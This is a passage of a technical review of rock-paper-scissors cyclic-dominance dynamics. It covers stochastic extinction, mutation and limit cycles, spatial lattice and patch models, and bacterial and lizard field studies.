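In zero-sum games with unequal payoffs, the strategy that is slowest to displace its competitor is the most likely to survive. Szolnoki and colleagues call this the "law of the weakest". In their example, A replaces B at rate 2, B replaces C at rate 1, and C replaces A at rate 1.5. At the coexistence equilibrium, A has a share of 2/9, B 1/3 and C 4/9. B is the weakest competitor, but it suppresses C so little that C is common and keeps A rare. A is the only strategy that displaces B, and its rarity puts it most at risk of dying out by chance. In a simulated population of 200, A and C died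 out, leaving only B.

Barendregt and Thomas found the same order of elimination in a version of the May–Leonard model. When all three species started with equal numbers, each was equally likely to disappear first. The species it had been displacing then usually won. The time to the first extinction depended mostly on how far the community started from the coexistence equilibrium.

### Births and deaths in the May–Leonard model

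Under the replicator equation with a fixed number of players, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. In an ecological model, the population size can also change, and even the last species may die out. Barendregt and Thomas compared two stochastic models whose average behaviour follows the same May–Leonard equations.

In the first model, individuals reproduce, and they die either spontaneously or through competition. Two species soon disappear. The third survives longer, but eventually enough of its members happen to die before reproducing that it goes extinct too. Barendregt and Thomas prove that total extinction is the only possible long-run outcome.

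The second model has no spontaneous deaths, and its birth rate equals the first model's birth rate minus the first model's spontaneous death rate, so the deterministic equations are the same. But a death from competition within a species requires two members of that species, so the last individual of the last species cannot die. One species survives forever, and its numbers fluctuate around the level the environment can support. The deterministic equations therefore do not even determine whether the community survives, because they include only the net growth rate, while survival depends on the separate birth and death rates.

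The third model describes the three mutually inhibiting groups of neurons mentioned earlier. In this model, spontaneous activation always revives a silent group. With G neurons in each group and a small rate m of spontaneous activation per neuron, the first neuron in the next group becomes active after an average time of 1/(Gm). A cycle includes three such waits, so it lasts about 3/(Gm) on average, or 3,000 time units for G = 10 and m = 10⁻⁴. The standard deviation of the length of these cycles is about 58 percent of the mean. In large groups, spontaneous activation is frequent enough that the cycle length approaches the fixed period of the deterministic equations.

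### How many rounds an attracting cycle lasts

Topaz simulated the political game, in which defenders of democratic norms, disruptors and a non-punishing public replace one another, with the following payoffs.

| Payoff to | against defenders | against non-punishers | against disruptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| defenders | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| non-punishers | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| disruptors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs are those of the earlier example, in which the heteroclinic cycle is attracting. Players follow the local update rule with w = 1. The largest possible payoff difference is 3.5, between defenders and non-punishers when nearly everyone is a disruptor. In that situation, a disruptor who meets a defender copies the defender with a probability of about 57 percent. Topaz reports all times in time units of the replicator equation, and one generation is about 0.286 of these units.

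Topaz ran the simulation 1,000 times for each population size. Each run began close to the coexistence equilibrium, with about 48 percent defenders, 30 percent non-punishers and 22 percent disruptors. Topaz counted a resurgence whenever disruptors rose above half the population after falling below a tenth.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first loss | 28 | 66 |
| Runs in which non-punishers disappear first | 74% | 89% |
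| Runs that end with defenders only | 73% | 89% |
| Resurgences before one strategy takes over | at most one in 77% of runs | median of two |

A hundredfold increase in population size added only 38 time units to the median. Near the equilibrium, departures from it grow at a rate of λ = 0.093. Random departures are smaller in the larger population, so they should need about ln(100)/(2 × 0.093), or 25, extra time units to reach the same size, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference. Strategies in a larger population can also survive at lower shares as the population cycles near the boundary.

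Non-punishers are vulnerable to extinction because they decline at rate 3 when nearly everyone is a disruptor, while the defenders who replace the disruptors grow at a rate of only 0.5. In one run with 1,000 players, non-punishers disappeared at about time 25, and by time 33 everyone was a defender. Defenders usually win and have the smallest gain of the three strategies, which resembles the law of the weakest, although this game is not zero-sum. With other payoffs, a different strategy might win.

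### Reintroducing lost strategies

In a second set of simulations, an updating player chose one of the three strategies at random with probability μ, instead of comparing payoffs. Disruptors now kept returning throughout the simulations. For 1,000 players, Topaz divided the total simulated time, 20 runs of 2,000 units each, by the number of resurgences.

| Reintroduction probability μ | Random choices per time unit | Time per resurgence |
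|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 35 | 14 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.35 | 92 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.035 | 519 |

At the lowest rate, most of the time per resurgence is the wait for a lost strategy to reappear. Each missing strategy returns about once every 86 time units and may then disappear again by chance. A lone non-punisher among defenders has a 44 percent chance of founding a lasting group, as does a lone disruptor among non-punishers. A lone defender among disruptors has a 25 percent chance. If the population lost every rare strategy at every stage, the three waits would total about 730 time units. The simulated time per resurgence is lower, probably because the population loses fewer strategies in some rounds and every run starts with all three.

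With 100 players and μ = 10⁻⁵, there were only 15 resurgences in 40,000 time units, and six of the 20 runs had none. With 1,000 or more players, disruptors were the majority 19 to 45 percent of the time, depending on N and μ. Reintroduction therefore prevents any strategy from being lost permanently, but in small populations one or two may be absent most of the time.

### From heteroclinic cycle to limit cycle

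In a very large population, reintroduction changes the deterministic equations. Mobilia lets each player mutate to each of the other two strategies at rate m, which gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + m(1 − 3xᵢ).

As noted earlier, any such mutation removes the heteroclinic cycle. The equal mixture remains an equilibrium, and with gains of 1 and losses of a, small departures from it grow at rate

λ = (a − 1)/6 − 3m.

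If losses exceed gains and the mutation rate is below (a − 1)/18, where a is the size of a loss, the population moves away from the mixture and settles into a limit cycle. At higher mutation rates, it moves toward the mixture. The critical rate is about 0.056 when losses are 2.

Mobilia's numerical example has losses of 1.225 and a critical mutation rate m of 0.0125. At m = 0.001, each strategy's share swings almost from 0 to 100 percent, but the cycles have a regular period and are much shorter than the ever longer cycles that occur without mutation. At m = 0.01, the swings are smaller and each cycle takes about 10 time units. At m = 0.02, the swings die away and each share approaches one third.

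Mutation also makes the system permanent, because a strategy that declines at rate a falls only to about m/a, as calculated earlier. With a = 2 and m = 0.001, this level is 0.05 percent, or about 500 players in a population of a million but half a player in a population of 1,000. Mutation at this rate would therefore protect all three strategies from chance loss only in the larger population.

Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, found limit cycles even when only one strategy mutates, and only into one other. Suppose the only mutation is that rock players occasionally become paper players. Paper's share near the all-rock corner then cannot fall much below the mutation rate, which limits how long the population stays there and keeps the other stays from lengthening indefinitely. Strategies can still become extremely rare. With losses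 of 2, gains of 1 and a mutation rate of 10⁻³, scissors fall to about 10⁻⁶ and rock to about 10⁻¹² on every circuit. Paper falls only to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, because rock players keep turning into paper players as rock recovers. This limit cycle would preserve all three strategies in an infinite population, but a finite population would need at least a trillion players to follow it.

### Recurrence is not evidence of a heteroclinic cycle

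With reintroduction, a finite population eventually returns to every possible combination of strategies, whatever the payoffs. Topaz therefore points out that repeated resurgences alone do not show that a heteroclinic mechanism causes them. The simulations also do not show whether the swings come from a limit cycle, chance or both.

Chance can sustain regular-looking oscillations around a mixture of strategies that the population would otherwise settle into. Mobilia simulated 300 players with losses of 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.01. In the deterministic equations, the oscillations die away at these values. The average shares over 200 runs settled at one third, but in each run the shares kept oscillating, with a typical period of about 14.5 time units. These oscillations, which Mobilia calls quasi-cycles, persist because random switching disturbs the population at all frequencies and the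 population responds most strongly near its natural frequency.

These fluctuations shrink as the population grows, whereas the swings of a limit cycle approach a fixed size. In this example, a strategy's share typically deviates from one third by about 8 percentage points. The deviation is proportional to 1/√N, so it would be about 0.8 points in a population of 30,000.

Near a former heteroclinic cycle in a large population, a tenfold cut in the mutation rate makes the rare strategies about ten times rarer, so each stay near a saddle lengthens by ln(10) divided by the expansion rate. With Topaz's payoffs, the three stays would lengthen by a total of about 9 time units. If the population has to wait for lost strategies to reappear, the same cut makes the wait ten times as long. In Topaz's simulations with 1,000 players, the first tenfold cut raised the time per resurgence by 10 units, from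 14 to 24, which fits slow passage near the saddles. The last tenfold cut raised it more than fivefold, from 92 to 519, which mainly reflects loss and reintroduction.

### Seasonal change

Payoffs that vary with the seasons can also produce irregular recurrence, even without chance or mutation. Sorin and colleagues alternated between a season with closed orbits and one with a stable limit cycle. When the limit-cycle season lasted 1,000 time units, a closed-orbit season of a quarter of a unit was enough to cause chaos.

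| Length of the closed-orbit season | State of the community at the end of each year |
|---|---|
| below 0.091 | varies without repeating |
| 0.091–0.194 | the same every year |
| 0.194–0.23 | repeats every two years |
| 0.23–0.236 | repeats every four years |
| above about 0.238 | mostly chaotic, with some periodic ranges |

Between the four-year pattern and chaos, the period doubles repeatedly over ever shorter ranges. These interruptions are so brief that the community stays close to the limit cycle, on which every species makes up at least about 1.9 percent of the community. The timing of the cycle can therefore be chaotic while minimum shares stay high. When both seasons lasted 1,000 units, two communities that initially differed by 10⁻⁹ had clearly diverged after about three years.

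The greater danger to diversity comes from a long closed-orbit season and a very short limit-cycle season. Once the product of the three shares is small, it falls on average by a fraction of about 0.087p per year, where p is the length of the short season. For p = 0.1, it halves in about 80 years. A finite population may lose a strategy sooner than that. By Reichenbach and colleagues' estimate, chance alone eliminates a strategy from a population of 1,000 in about 620 time units, less than a single closed-orbit season of 1,000 units. Lengthening the limit-cycle season makes the product occasionally jump up from values near zero. In Sorin and colleagues' equations, all three species recover in these bursts, but a finite population could lose one before the first burst.

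## Simulations with space and movement

If players interact only with their neighbours, a strategy can disappear from one place and survive in another, whereas in a well-mixed population it dies out everywhere at once. Suppose three ponds each contain a rock-paper-scissors community, and one is mostly rock, one mostly paper and one mostly scissors. If scissors die out in the rock pond, they can return without mutation once paper has taken over that pond, because migrants can bring them from another pond. Migration fails to restore them if all the ponds go through the cycle in step, because a strategy that is rare in one pond is then rare in all of them.

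### A mobility threshold

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated a square lattice in which each site holds one individual or is empty. Three kinds of event can occur between neighbouring sites:

- Selection: an individual kills a neighbour of the species it beats, leaving an empty site.
- Reproduction: an individual places a copy of itself on an empty site.
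- Movement: an individual swaps places with a neighbour or moves to an empty site.

Without space, these rules lead to May–Leonard equations with an attracting heteroclinic cycle. Reichenbach and colleagues set the rates of selection and reproduction to 1 and varied the rate of movement, ε. They defined mobility as M = 2ε/N, where N is the number of sites. M is proportional to the fraction of the lattice that an individual explores in one time unit. They started each simulation with individuals placed at random and checked whether only one species remained after N time units.

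The outcome changed at a mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. As the lattice grows, the probability of extinction tends to zero below this threshold and to one above it. Below the threshold, the species form rotating spiral waves in which each species advances into the territory of the one it beats. The wavelength is proportional to the square root of the mobility, so quadrupling the mobility doubles the size of the spirals. At the threshold, the spirals outgrow the lattice. Different regions are then no longer at different stages of the cycle, and one species takes over, with equal chances for all three.

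Because the threshold is a fraction of the lattice, a larger habitat tolerates more movement. The threshold corresponds to ε = 9 on a lattice of 200 × 200 sites and to ε = 225 on one of 1,000 × 1,000. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) likewise notes that the critical rate of movement depends on the size of the lattice. Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second for bacteria with about ten generations a day on a dish ten centimetres wide. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can exceed this.

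Even below the threshold, a finite lattice without mutation eventually loses species, but this can take extremely long. Dobramysl, Mobilia and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems*, report that below the threshold the average extinction time grows exponentially with the side length of the lattice, while above the threshold it grows only in proportion to the number of sites. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) describes how, once a spiral spans the whole system, the total numbers of each species swing so widely that one may die out.

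### Waves that resemble the heteroclinic cycle

Far from its centre, a spiral looks like a series of parallel waves. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge (2017), in *Spirals and heteroclinic cycles in a spatially extended Rock–Paper–Scissors model*, analysed these waves with equations for the densities a, b and c of three species, where b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. The equation for a is

∂a/∂t = a[1 − (a + b + c) − (p + z)b + zc] + ∇²a,

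and the other two have the same form. As in the earlier model with empty sites, winners remove losers at rate p and replace them at rate z, which gives an expansion rate of z and a contraction rate of p + z. The last term represents random movement.

A travelling wave keeps its shape while it moves at a constant speed. In a frame moving with the wave, the densities depend only on position, which takes the role that time has in the equations without space. The wave then corresponds to a periodic orbit whose period is the wavelength. Very long waves have profiles close to the heteroclinic cycle, with long stretches where one species has a density near 1, separated by narrow fronts.

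For p = 3.2 and z = 0.8, faster waves are longer. The shortest waves have a length of 12.4 and a speed of 1.32, and the wavelength tends to infinity as the speed approaches 1.79. This limiting speed equals 2√z, the minimum speed of a single front in which the invading species grows at rate z. If z is larger than p/2, the limit is higher than 2√z. In a later paper, *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations* (2019), Postlethwaite and Rucklidge show that the waves can approach the heteroclinic cycle in three different ways. In one of these, which occurs when z is small, longer waves are not always faster.

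The centre of the spiral determines which of these waves appears. The three densities there stay close to the coexistence equilibrium, and the spiral rotates at about two thirds of the frequency of small oscillations around that equilibrium. In the example, the predicted frequency was 0.447 and the simulated spiral's was 0.440. Its waves had a length of 22.5 and a speed of 1.58, so each place repeated the whole cycle with a fixed period of 14.3 time units. Without space, each stay near a single-species state would eventually be five times as long as the previous one.

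Densities between fronts can still be extremely low. For p = 3.2, z = 0.2 and a wavelength of 200, Postlethwaite and Rucklidge's formula for the wave profile gives a minimum density of about 10⁻³⁴. In a real population, a species at that density would be locally absent until the next front arrived.

Some spirals are unstable. For p = 3.2, Postlethwaite and Rucklidge found spirals that filled a large area when z was between 0.2 and 1.2. Outside this range, the outer arms broke up. *Stability of periodic travelling waves in a Rock-Paper-Scissors model* (Hasan and Osinga, 2019) calculates how fast disturbances grow on unstable waves in one dimension, and direct simulations confirm the rates. As of 2017, nobody had observed such spirals among competing species in nature or in experiments. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge suggest that real spirals might be larger than the area studied or smaller than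 the distance between samples.

### Three routes to extinction along a line

Space protects diversity less well in one dimension. Rulands, Reichenbach and Frey (2010), in *Three-fold way to extinction in populations of cyclically competing species*, simulated the same kind of competition on a ring of sites, each with room for many individuals. They measured the time until only one species remained and found three ways this could happen.

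The first route to extinction, rapid annihilation, happens early. Chance soon produces regions that are each dominated by a single species, and each boundary moves into the territory of the losing species. If rock has paper on both sides, for example, the two boundaries move towards each other and squeeze rock out.

In other runs, the regions line up in cyclic order, so all the boundaries move round the ring in the same direction at the same average speed. These travelling waves can last a long time, but the boundaries also move randomly relative to one another, so eventually two of them meet and the region between them disappears.

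The third route follows the heteroclinic cycle. One species takes over nearly the whole ring, a second dies out, and only a few individuals remain of the third, which beats the common one. Spatial patterns have little effect at this stage, so these few spread as slowly as they would in a non-spatial model where winners remove losers but do not replace them. The second extinction can therefore take a time of order N, where N is the ring's total capacity.

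Rulands and colleagues found only this third route, apart from early annihilation, when the diffusion rate exceeded about 8 × 10⁻⁴, in units where the ring has length 1. Their theoretical threshold was 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, the rate at which one wavelength equals the length of the ring. Just below the threshold, both waves and heteroclinic cycling occurred. At a diffusion rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the longest extinction times grew like (ln N)³ in populations smaller than about N = 20,000, in which waves lasted longest, and like N in larger ones.

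In large populations, the longest times on the heteroclinic route are mostly the wait for a second species to disappear after the first is lost, so all three species coexist for only part of that time.

### Linked patches with different payoffs

In *Spatial heterogeneity promotes coexistence of rock–paper–scissors metacommunities*, Schreiber and Killingback (2013) let gains and losses vary between patches, whereas the models above use the same rules everywhere. Players meet at random within each patch, and some of their offspring disperse to other patches. As before, an isolated patch is permanent if the product of its three gains exceeds the product of its three losses.

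For linked patches, Schreiber and Killingback calculate two rates for each strategy across the whole landscape. For example, the invasion rate of paper is its growth rate when it is rare and every patch contains rock, and the exclusion rate of scissors is the rate at which they decline in the same landscape. The system is permanent if the product of the three invasion rates exceeds the product of the three exclusion rates. If the inequality is reversed, populations near the boundary approach the heteroclinic cycle.

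When very few offspring disperse, a rare invader's growth depends on the patch where it gains most, because its descendants there soon outnumber those elsewhere. A declining strategy lasts longest in the patch where it loses least. The condition therefore compares the largest gains with the smallest losses, even if these occur in different patches. When offspring spread evenly over all patches, it compares average gains with average losses.

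Suppose there are two patches. In one, a win adds 1.7 to a strategy's payoff and a loss subtracts 2. In the other, a win adds 0.85 and a loss subtracts 1. Each patch would lose strategies on its own. With a basic reproductive rate of 3 and a death rate of 1, Schreiber and Killingback's equations give the following rates, which are the same for all three strategies.

| Offspring that disperse | Invasion rate | Exclusion rate | Outcome |
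|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.57 | 0.33 | permanent |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.39 | permanent |
| about 22% | 0.44 | 0.44 | threshold |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.50 | heteroclinic cycle attracts |

Schreiber and Killingback simulated 30 patches in which the gain was always 85 percent of the loss, with losses ranging from 1 to nearly 2. At low dispersal, every patch kept cycling, and each strategy was common in some patches and rare in others, a pattern they call "hide and seek". At intermediate dispersal, the swings died down and each strategy's minimum share rose to about one third. Above a threshold level of dispersal, the patches cycled in step and the minimum fell abruptly to zero. Local diversity was therefore greatest at a dispersal level not far below this threshold.

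Whether more movement does harm can depend on the payoffs. In a second example, each strategy gains b from a win in one third of the patches and nothing from a win elsewhere, while every loss lowers its payoff by 1. No patch can keep all three strategies on its own. If b exceeds 3, the average gain exceeds the average loss, and the linked patches are permanent at every level of dispersal. If b is between 1 and 3, they are permanent only when dispersal is low enough.

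If all patches have the same payoffs, the invasion and exclusion rates do not depend on dispersal, so linking the patches cannot make an attracting cycle repel. Strategies may still persist as travelling waves, but only if different places start at, or reach, different stages of the cycle. A population with the same mixture everywhere can follow the heteroclinic cycle as if there were no space. Differences in payoffs between patches can provide permanence, while local interaction in a uniform habitat provides long coexistence from suitable starting arrangements.

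Movement also has different roles in the two models. On the lattice, offspring spread to neighbouring sites, so species can coexist even if individuals never move. Extra movement mainly enlarges the waves. Isolated patches have no such exchange, so they need some dispersal to resupply them.

### When movement brings places into step

Patches can stay synchronised even when movement between them is slow. Sorin and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Spectral Stability Correspondence between Networks and Continuous Media*, linked identical communities that would each settle on its own into the stable limit cycle described earlier, with γ = 0.5 and α about 2.34. Only the first species migrated. With two patches, synchronised oscillations were stable at low migration rates, became unstable at a rate of about 0.19 and regained stability at higher rates. At the point where synchrony is lost, the patch that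 is ahead in one cycle falls behind in the next.

A network of three patches lost and regained synchrony twice, as the oscillations were unstable at migration rates of 0.068–0.088 and again at 0.113–0.147. No species needs resupply in this example, because the limit cycle keeps them all well above zero, but the result contradicts the expectation that less movement means less synchrony.

Uniform oscillations can also break up in continuous space. Sorin, Nepomnyashchy and Volpert (2025) studied the case with closed orbits, α = 2 and β = 0, in *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model*. Very long-wave disturbances died away, but shorter ones could grow and alternate from one cycle to the next. Regions can therefore get out of step even when their conditions are the same.

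Links between distant sites can have the same effect as fast movement. On a lattice with only short-range interactions, the swings in different regions average out, so each strategy's overall share stays nearly constant even though each region cycles. *Globally synchronized oscillations in complex cyclic games* (2014) explains that long-range links allow the whole population to oscillate together. *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks* finds this change even when every site keeps four neighbours, so the change does not require more contacts per player. Schreiber and Killingback cite 2004 work by Szabó and colleagues in which species went extinct once the proportion of long-range links exceeded a critical value.

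### Which results depend on the lattice rules

Species can coexist without forming spirals. If winners directly replace losers and there are no empty sites, the equations without space have closed orbits instead of an attracting cycle. Dobramysl and colleagues report that on a square lattice the species then still coexist, without spirals, for a time that grows exponentially with the side length. Spirals and plane waves can appear under this rule if individuals interact over a long enough range.

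The replacement rate affects the patterns even when winners also remove losers. In simulations with a small mutation rate and removal and reproduction rates of 1, Dobramysl and colleagues found stable spirals at a replacement rate of 0.6, spirals with unstable arms at 1.2, and no spirals at 1.8. A lack of spirals is therefore not evidence that space has no effect on diversity.

Coexistence on the lattice also persists with some variation in rates. According to Dobramysl and colleagues, the results of the May–Leonard model change little if reaction or movement rates vary randomly. *Biodiversity in models of cyclic dominance is preserved by heterogeneity* (2016) finds that differences in invasion rates between sites help to preserve diversity.

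*Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2026) again finds stable spirals at low and intermediate mobility and loss of diversity at high mobility. But stronger higher-order interactions, which involve more than two individuals at once, lower the mobility at which species disappear. In *Neutral species facilitate coexistence among cyclically competing species under birth and death* (2026), a fourth species that stays out of the cycle can promote coexistence by getting between the competitors. If this species intervenes in the opposite way, the other three remain at low densities, which may put them at risk.

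A small number of neighbours can also favour one strategy over the others. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, analysed networks in which everyone has k neighbours and offspring replace a random neighbour. Relatives tend to be neighbours, so a strategy's payoff against itself matters more when k is small. For a few invaders of strategy i in a population of paper, paper has the higher fitness if

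(payoff of paper against paper − payoff of i against i) + (k − 2)(payoff of paper against paper − payoff of i against paper) > 0.

If paper earns 1 against itself, while scissors earn 1.25 against paper and 0 against themselves, paper has the advantage when k is below 6. Under the replicator equation, scissors would invade paper regardless of what they earn against themselves. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix therefore changes the dynamics here, although it does not under the replicator equation.

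Dubey and Chakraborty found that the paper strategy can resist rock and scissors together on sparsely connected networks of up to 200 players. However, they started from a game in which every strategy does worst against itself, so when nearly everyone plays one strategy, both of the others can grow, and there is no heteroclinic cycle. For a game with such a cycle, their weak-selection formulas imply that a few scissors players in a large population of paper players are more likely to take over than they would be by chance alone, however many neighbours each player has.

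## Experiments and field studies on organisms

The lattice models predict that three competitors in a loop coexist for longer if each individual meets only its neighbours. Biologists have tested this with bacteria, which go through dozens of generations in a week. For animals, the evidence comes mainly from yearly field counts.

### Toxin-producing bacteria on plates and in flasks

Some strains of *E. coli* release colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. A colicin producer kills sensitive bacteria. Sensitive bacteria outgrow a resistant strain because the mutation that keeps the toxin out also reduces nutrient uptake. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows the producer's growth. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr, Brendan Bohannan and colleagues grew three such strains together (described in Quanta Magazine's *Biodiversity May Thrive Through Games of Rock-Paper-Scissors*,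 2020).

The researchers compared three environments for a week, or about 66 generations, with three replicates of each. On the static plates, they placed droplets of the strains at 31 points of a regular grid. Every day they pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample of the bacteria without disturbing their pattern. For the mixed plates, they pressed the old plate down several times at different angles to scramble the pattern. In the third environment, shaken flasks, the strains mixed constantly.

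All three strains stayed at high densities on the static plates. Photographs showed producers advancing into patches of sensitive bacteria, and resistant bacteria into patches of producers. In the flasks, the sensitive strain fell below the detection limit within about a day and the producer within about five days, so only the resistant strain remained. The mixed plates gave nearly the same result as the flasks, so the losses were caused by mixing rather than by the liquid. Runs with other starting arrangements had the same outcomes.

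The strains in the flasks disappeared in a single pass through part of the loop. The accompanying simulation suggests that a well-mixed culture may not have a heteroclinic cycle. In one of its examples, producers die with probability 1/3 per update, and sensitive bacteria die with probability 1/4 plus 3/4 of the fraction of sites that producers occupy. Producers therefore gain on sensitive bacteria only if they occupy more than a ninth of all sites. Small numbers of producers or resistant bacteria die out in a sensitive population, so the all-sensitive state is not a saddle. The all-defector state in the tit-for-tat model is not a saddle either.

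*Spatial structure*, a review from February 2026, gives a biological reason for this threshold. When rare producers kill other bacteria in a mixed culture, bacteria that make no toxin share the benefits. On a plate, a clump of producers is already common locally and can take over the space it clears.

The growth advantages in this loop are not specific to one medium. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that the sensitive strain grew fastest and the producer slowest in all three media tested. But the gap between these two strains varied with the nutrients, so the balance of the game may change with the environment even if the order of growth rates stays the same.

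Local contact also does not always preserve diversity. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) let mixed colonies of three *E. coli* strains spread into empty space. When each strain outcompeted the next in a loop, the sensitive strain died out.

### The same contest in mice

In 2004 Kirkup and Riley had the three strains compete in the intestines of 72 mice. They first gave the mice streptomycin, which removed the relatives of *E. coli* already living there, and then introduced streptomycin-resistant versions of the strains. Each cage held three mice, which started with one strain each, and the bacteria could pass from mouse to mouse. They tested the toxin colicin E1 in twelve cages and colicin E2 in the other twelve.

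Kirkup and Riley sampled the E1 mice twice a week for 12 weeks and found about a hundred changes of the dominant strain. Statistical tests supported all three steps of the loop. Nearly every sample contained a single strain, although the method could not detect a second strain that made up less than 1 percent. Some cages ended with only sensitive bacteria and others with only resistant ones. None ended with only producers, which had disappeared from all but two cages by week 7.

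The E2 experiment had only 43 changes, and the sensitive strain never returned after it disappeared. The data supported two steps of the loop but did not show whether sensitive bacteria displace resistant ones. To test this, Kirkup and Riley put a mouse with sensitive bacteria into each cage that the resistant strain had taken over. The sensitive bacteria displaced the resistant strain in 11 of 16 mice, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.055).

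Diversity disappeared quickly from individual mice, more slowly from cages and most slowly from the whole set of cages. This fits the models of linked patches, although each cage held only three mice, so a lost strain had few places to return from. Wild mice live in groups of 5 to 100, and Kirkup and Riley expected strains to last longer in those groups.

The bacteria in each mouse switched from nearly all one strain to nearly all another, as a population near a heteroclinic cycle would, but the cause may be different. Strains that had apparently vanished reappeared 32 times, and Kirkup and Riley suspected that undetected minorities had survived inside the mice. A new strain could also arrive from a cage-mate. The time between changes therefore depends partly on how often bacteria pass between mice, as well as on how rare the next strain has become.

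Kirkup and Riley also tried to estimate the six payoffs of a general rock-paper-scissors game from their data. Their models either risked overfitting or needed questionable assumptions about how lost strains returned. The experiment is therefore evidence of which strain displaces which, but we cannot tell from it whether losses exceeded gains.

### Engineered strains and the weakest toxin

Michael Liao, Jeff Hasty and colleagues first built a loop of bacterial strains to keep mutants from taking over engineered populations. Engineered bacteria grow slightly more slowly than mutants that have switched off the added genes, so the mutants often take over within 36 hours. In 2019 the group presented three strains of *E. coli*. Each made its own toxin and was immune to that toxin and to the toxin of one other strain. Quanta Magazine reports that the group added the strains one after another, so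 that each new strain killed the mutants of the one before it.

The cycle in this experiment depended on the researchers adding the next strain each time. They also loaded all three strains together into a device with many tiny chambers. According to *Synthetic biologists extend functional life of cancer fighting circuitry in microbes* (2019), the strains competed until only one was left in each chamber.

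Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, followed a similar trio on agar plates for up to 30 days. They argued that the seven days of the 2002 experiment were too few to show whether a loop maintains diversity. Their strains, called Red, Green and Blue, grew at similar rates but had toxins of different strengths. In contests between two strains, Red eliminated Green before day 5, Green eliminated Blue by day 6, and Blue took 7 days to eliminate Red.

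When Liao and colleagues plated all three strains together in equal numbers, Blue took over at four of five starting densities. It also won when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid. Blue could have won because it had the weakest toxin or because it was the enemy of Red, the strain with the strongest. To separate these explanations, they swapped the immunity genes, which reversed the loop but left the relative strengths of the toxins unchanged.

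| | Original loop | Reversed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Red (strongest toxin) kills | Green | Blue |
| Green (intermediate toxin) kills | Blue | Red |
| Blue (weakest toxin) kills | Red | Green |
| Winner if the enemy of the strongest wins | Blue | Green |
| Winner if the weakest wins | Blue | Blue |
| Actual winner | Blue | Blue |

The blue strain won again, as the law of the weakest predicts. Liao and colleagues ran each combination of loop and density only once, but they got the same result at more than one density.

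But the weakest strain does not always win. In their simulations of a 150 × 150 lattice, with 100 runs for each set of toxin strengths, Blue always won when Green's toxin was nearly as strong as Red's. When Green's toxin was nearly as weak as Blue's, Green was the most likely winner. At intermediate strengths, all three strains could coexist for the whole simulation, which represented about 170 days. They could coexist over a wider range of strengths if they started in three separate clusters. Red never won from a uniform start, but it could win from the centre of concentric rings, where the strain around it shielded it from Blue.

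On one of the real plates, all three strains survived the full 30 days. Blue had nearly covered the plate when a small patch of Green began to spread into Blue's territory, and Red then spread into Green's. After that, the strains seemed to settle at unequal shares, with Blue the most common. The plate shows how a spatial refuge can rescue a rare strain, but we can't judge from a single plate how often this happens.

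### Three kinds of male lizard

The best-known example in the wild is the side-blotched lizard of California's Inner Coast Range. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) still uses it to introduce the subject. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males look like females, hold no territory and sneak matings. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males sneak into orange males' large territories, and blue males successfully guard their mates against yellow males.

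Sinervo and Lively studied these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. From 1991 on, they followed 62 to 127 males and 106 to 189 females each year, mapped their home ranges and worked out how many females each male had to himself and how many he shared with other males. Blue males were especially common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995.

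The colours of each male's neighbours helped to explain these changes. In 1992, a yellow male gained exclusive access to 0.23 more females for each orange neighbour, and his share of other females rose by 0.54. In 1993, an orange male gained 1.10 females for each blue neighbour, and in 1995 he lost a share of 0.55 females for each yellow neighbour. These effects support the direction of selection independently of the cycle itself. But the lizards mature in one year, so the study covered only about five generations and one circuit of the cycle.

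Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used a longer record from the same area, with yearly counts from 1990 to 2013. They also used an experiment begun in 1999, when researchers stocked three other outcrops with young lizards from laboratory crosses. At the start, the variant for orange was the most common on one outcrop (52 percent), blue on another (44 percent) and yellow on the third (56 percent). Within 10 generations, the three new populations and the original one were cycling in step, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to their shared climate.

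They fitted a discrete-time version of the replicator equation to all four populations. The best reply to each type was the one the loop predicts, but the worst reply was the type itself. All six invasion rates are therefore positive, which rules out a heteroclinic cycle between single-type states. The fitted equations instead have a strongly attracting mixture and reproduce oscillations of four to five years.

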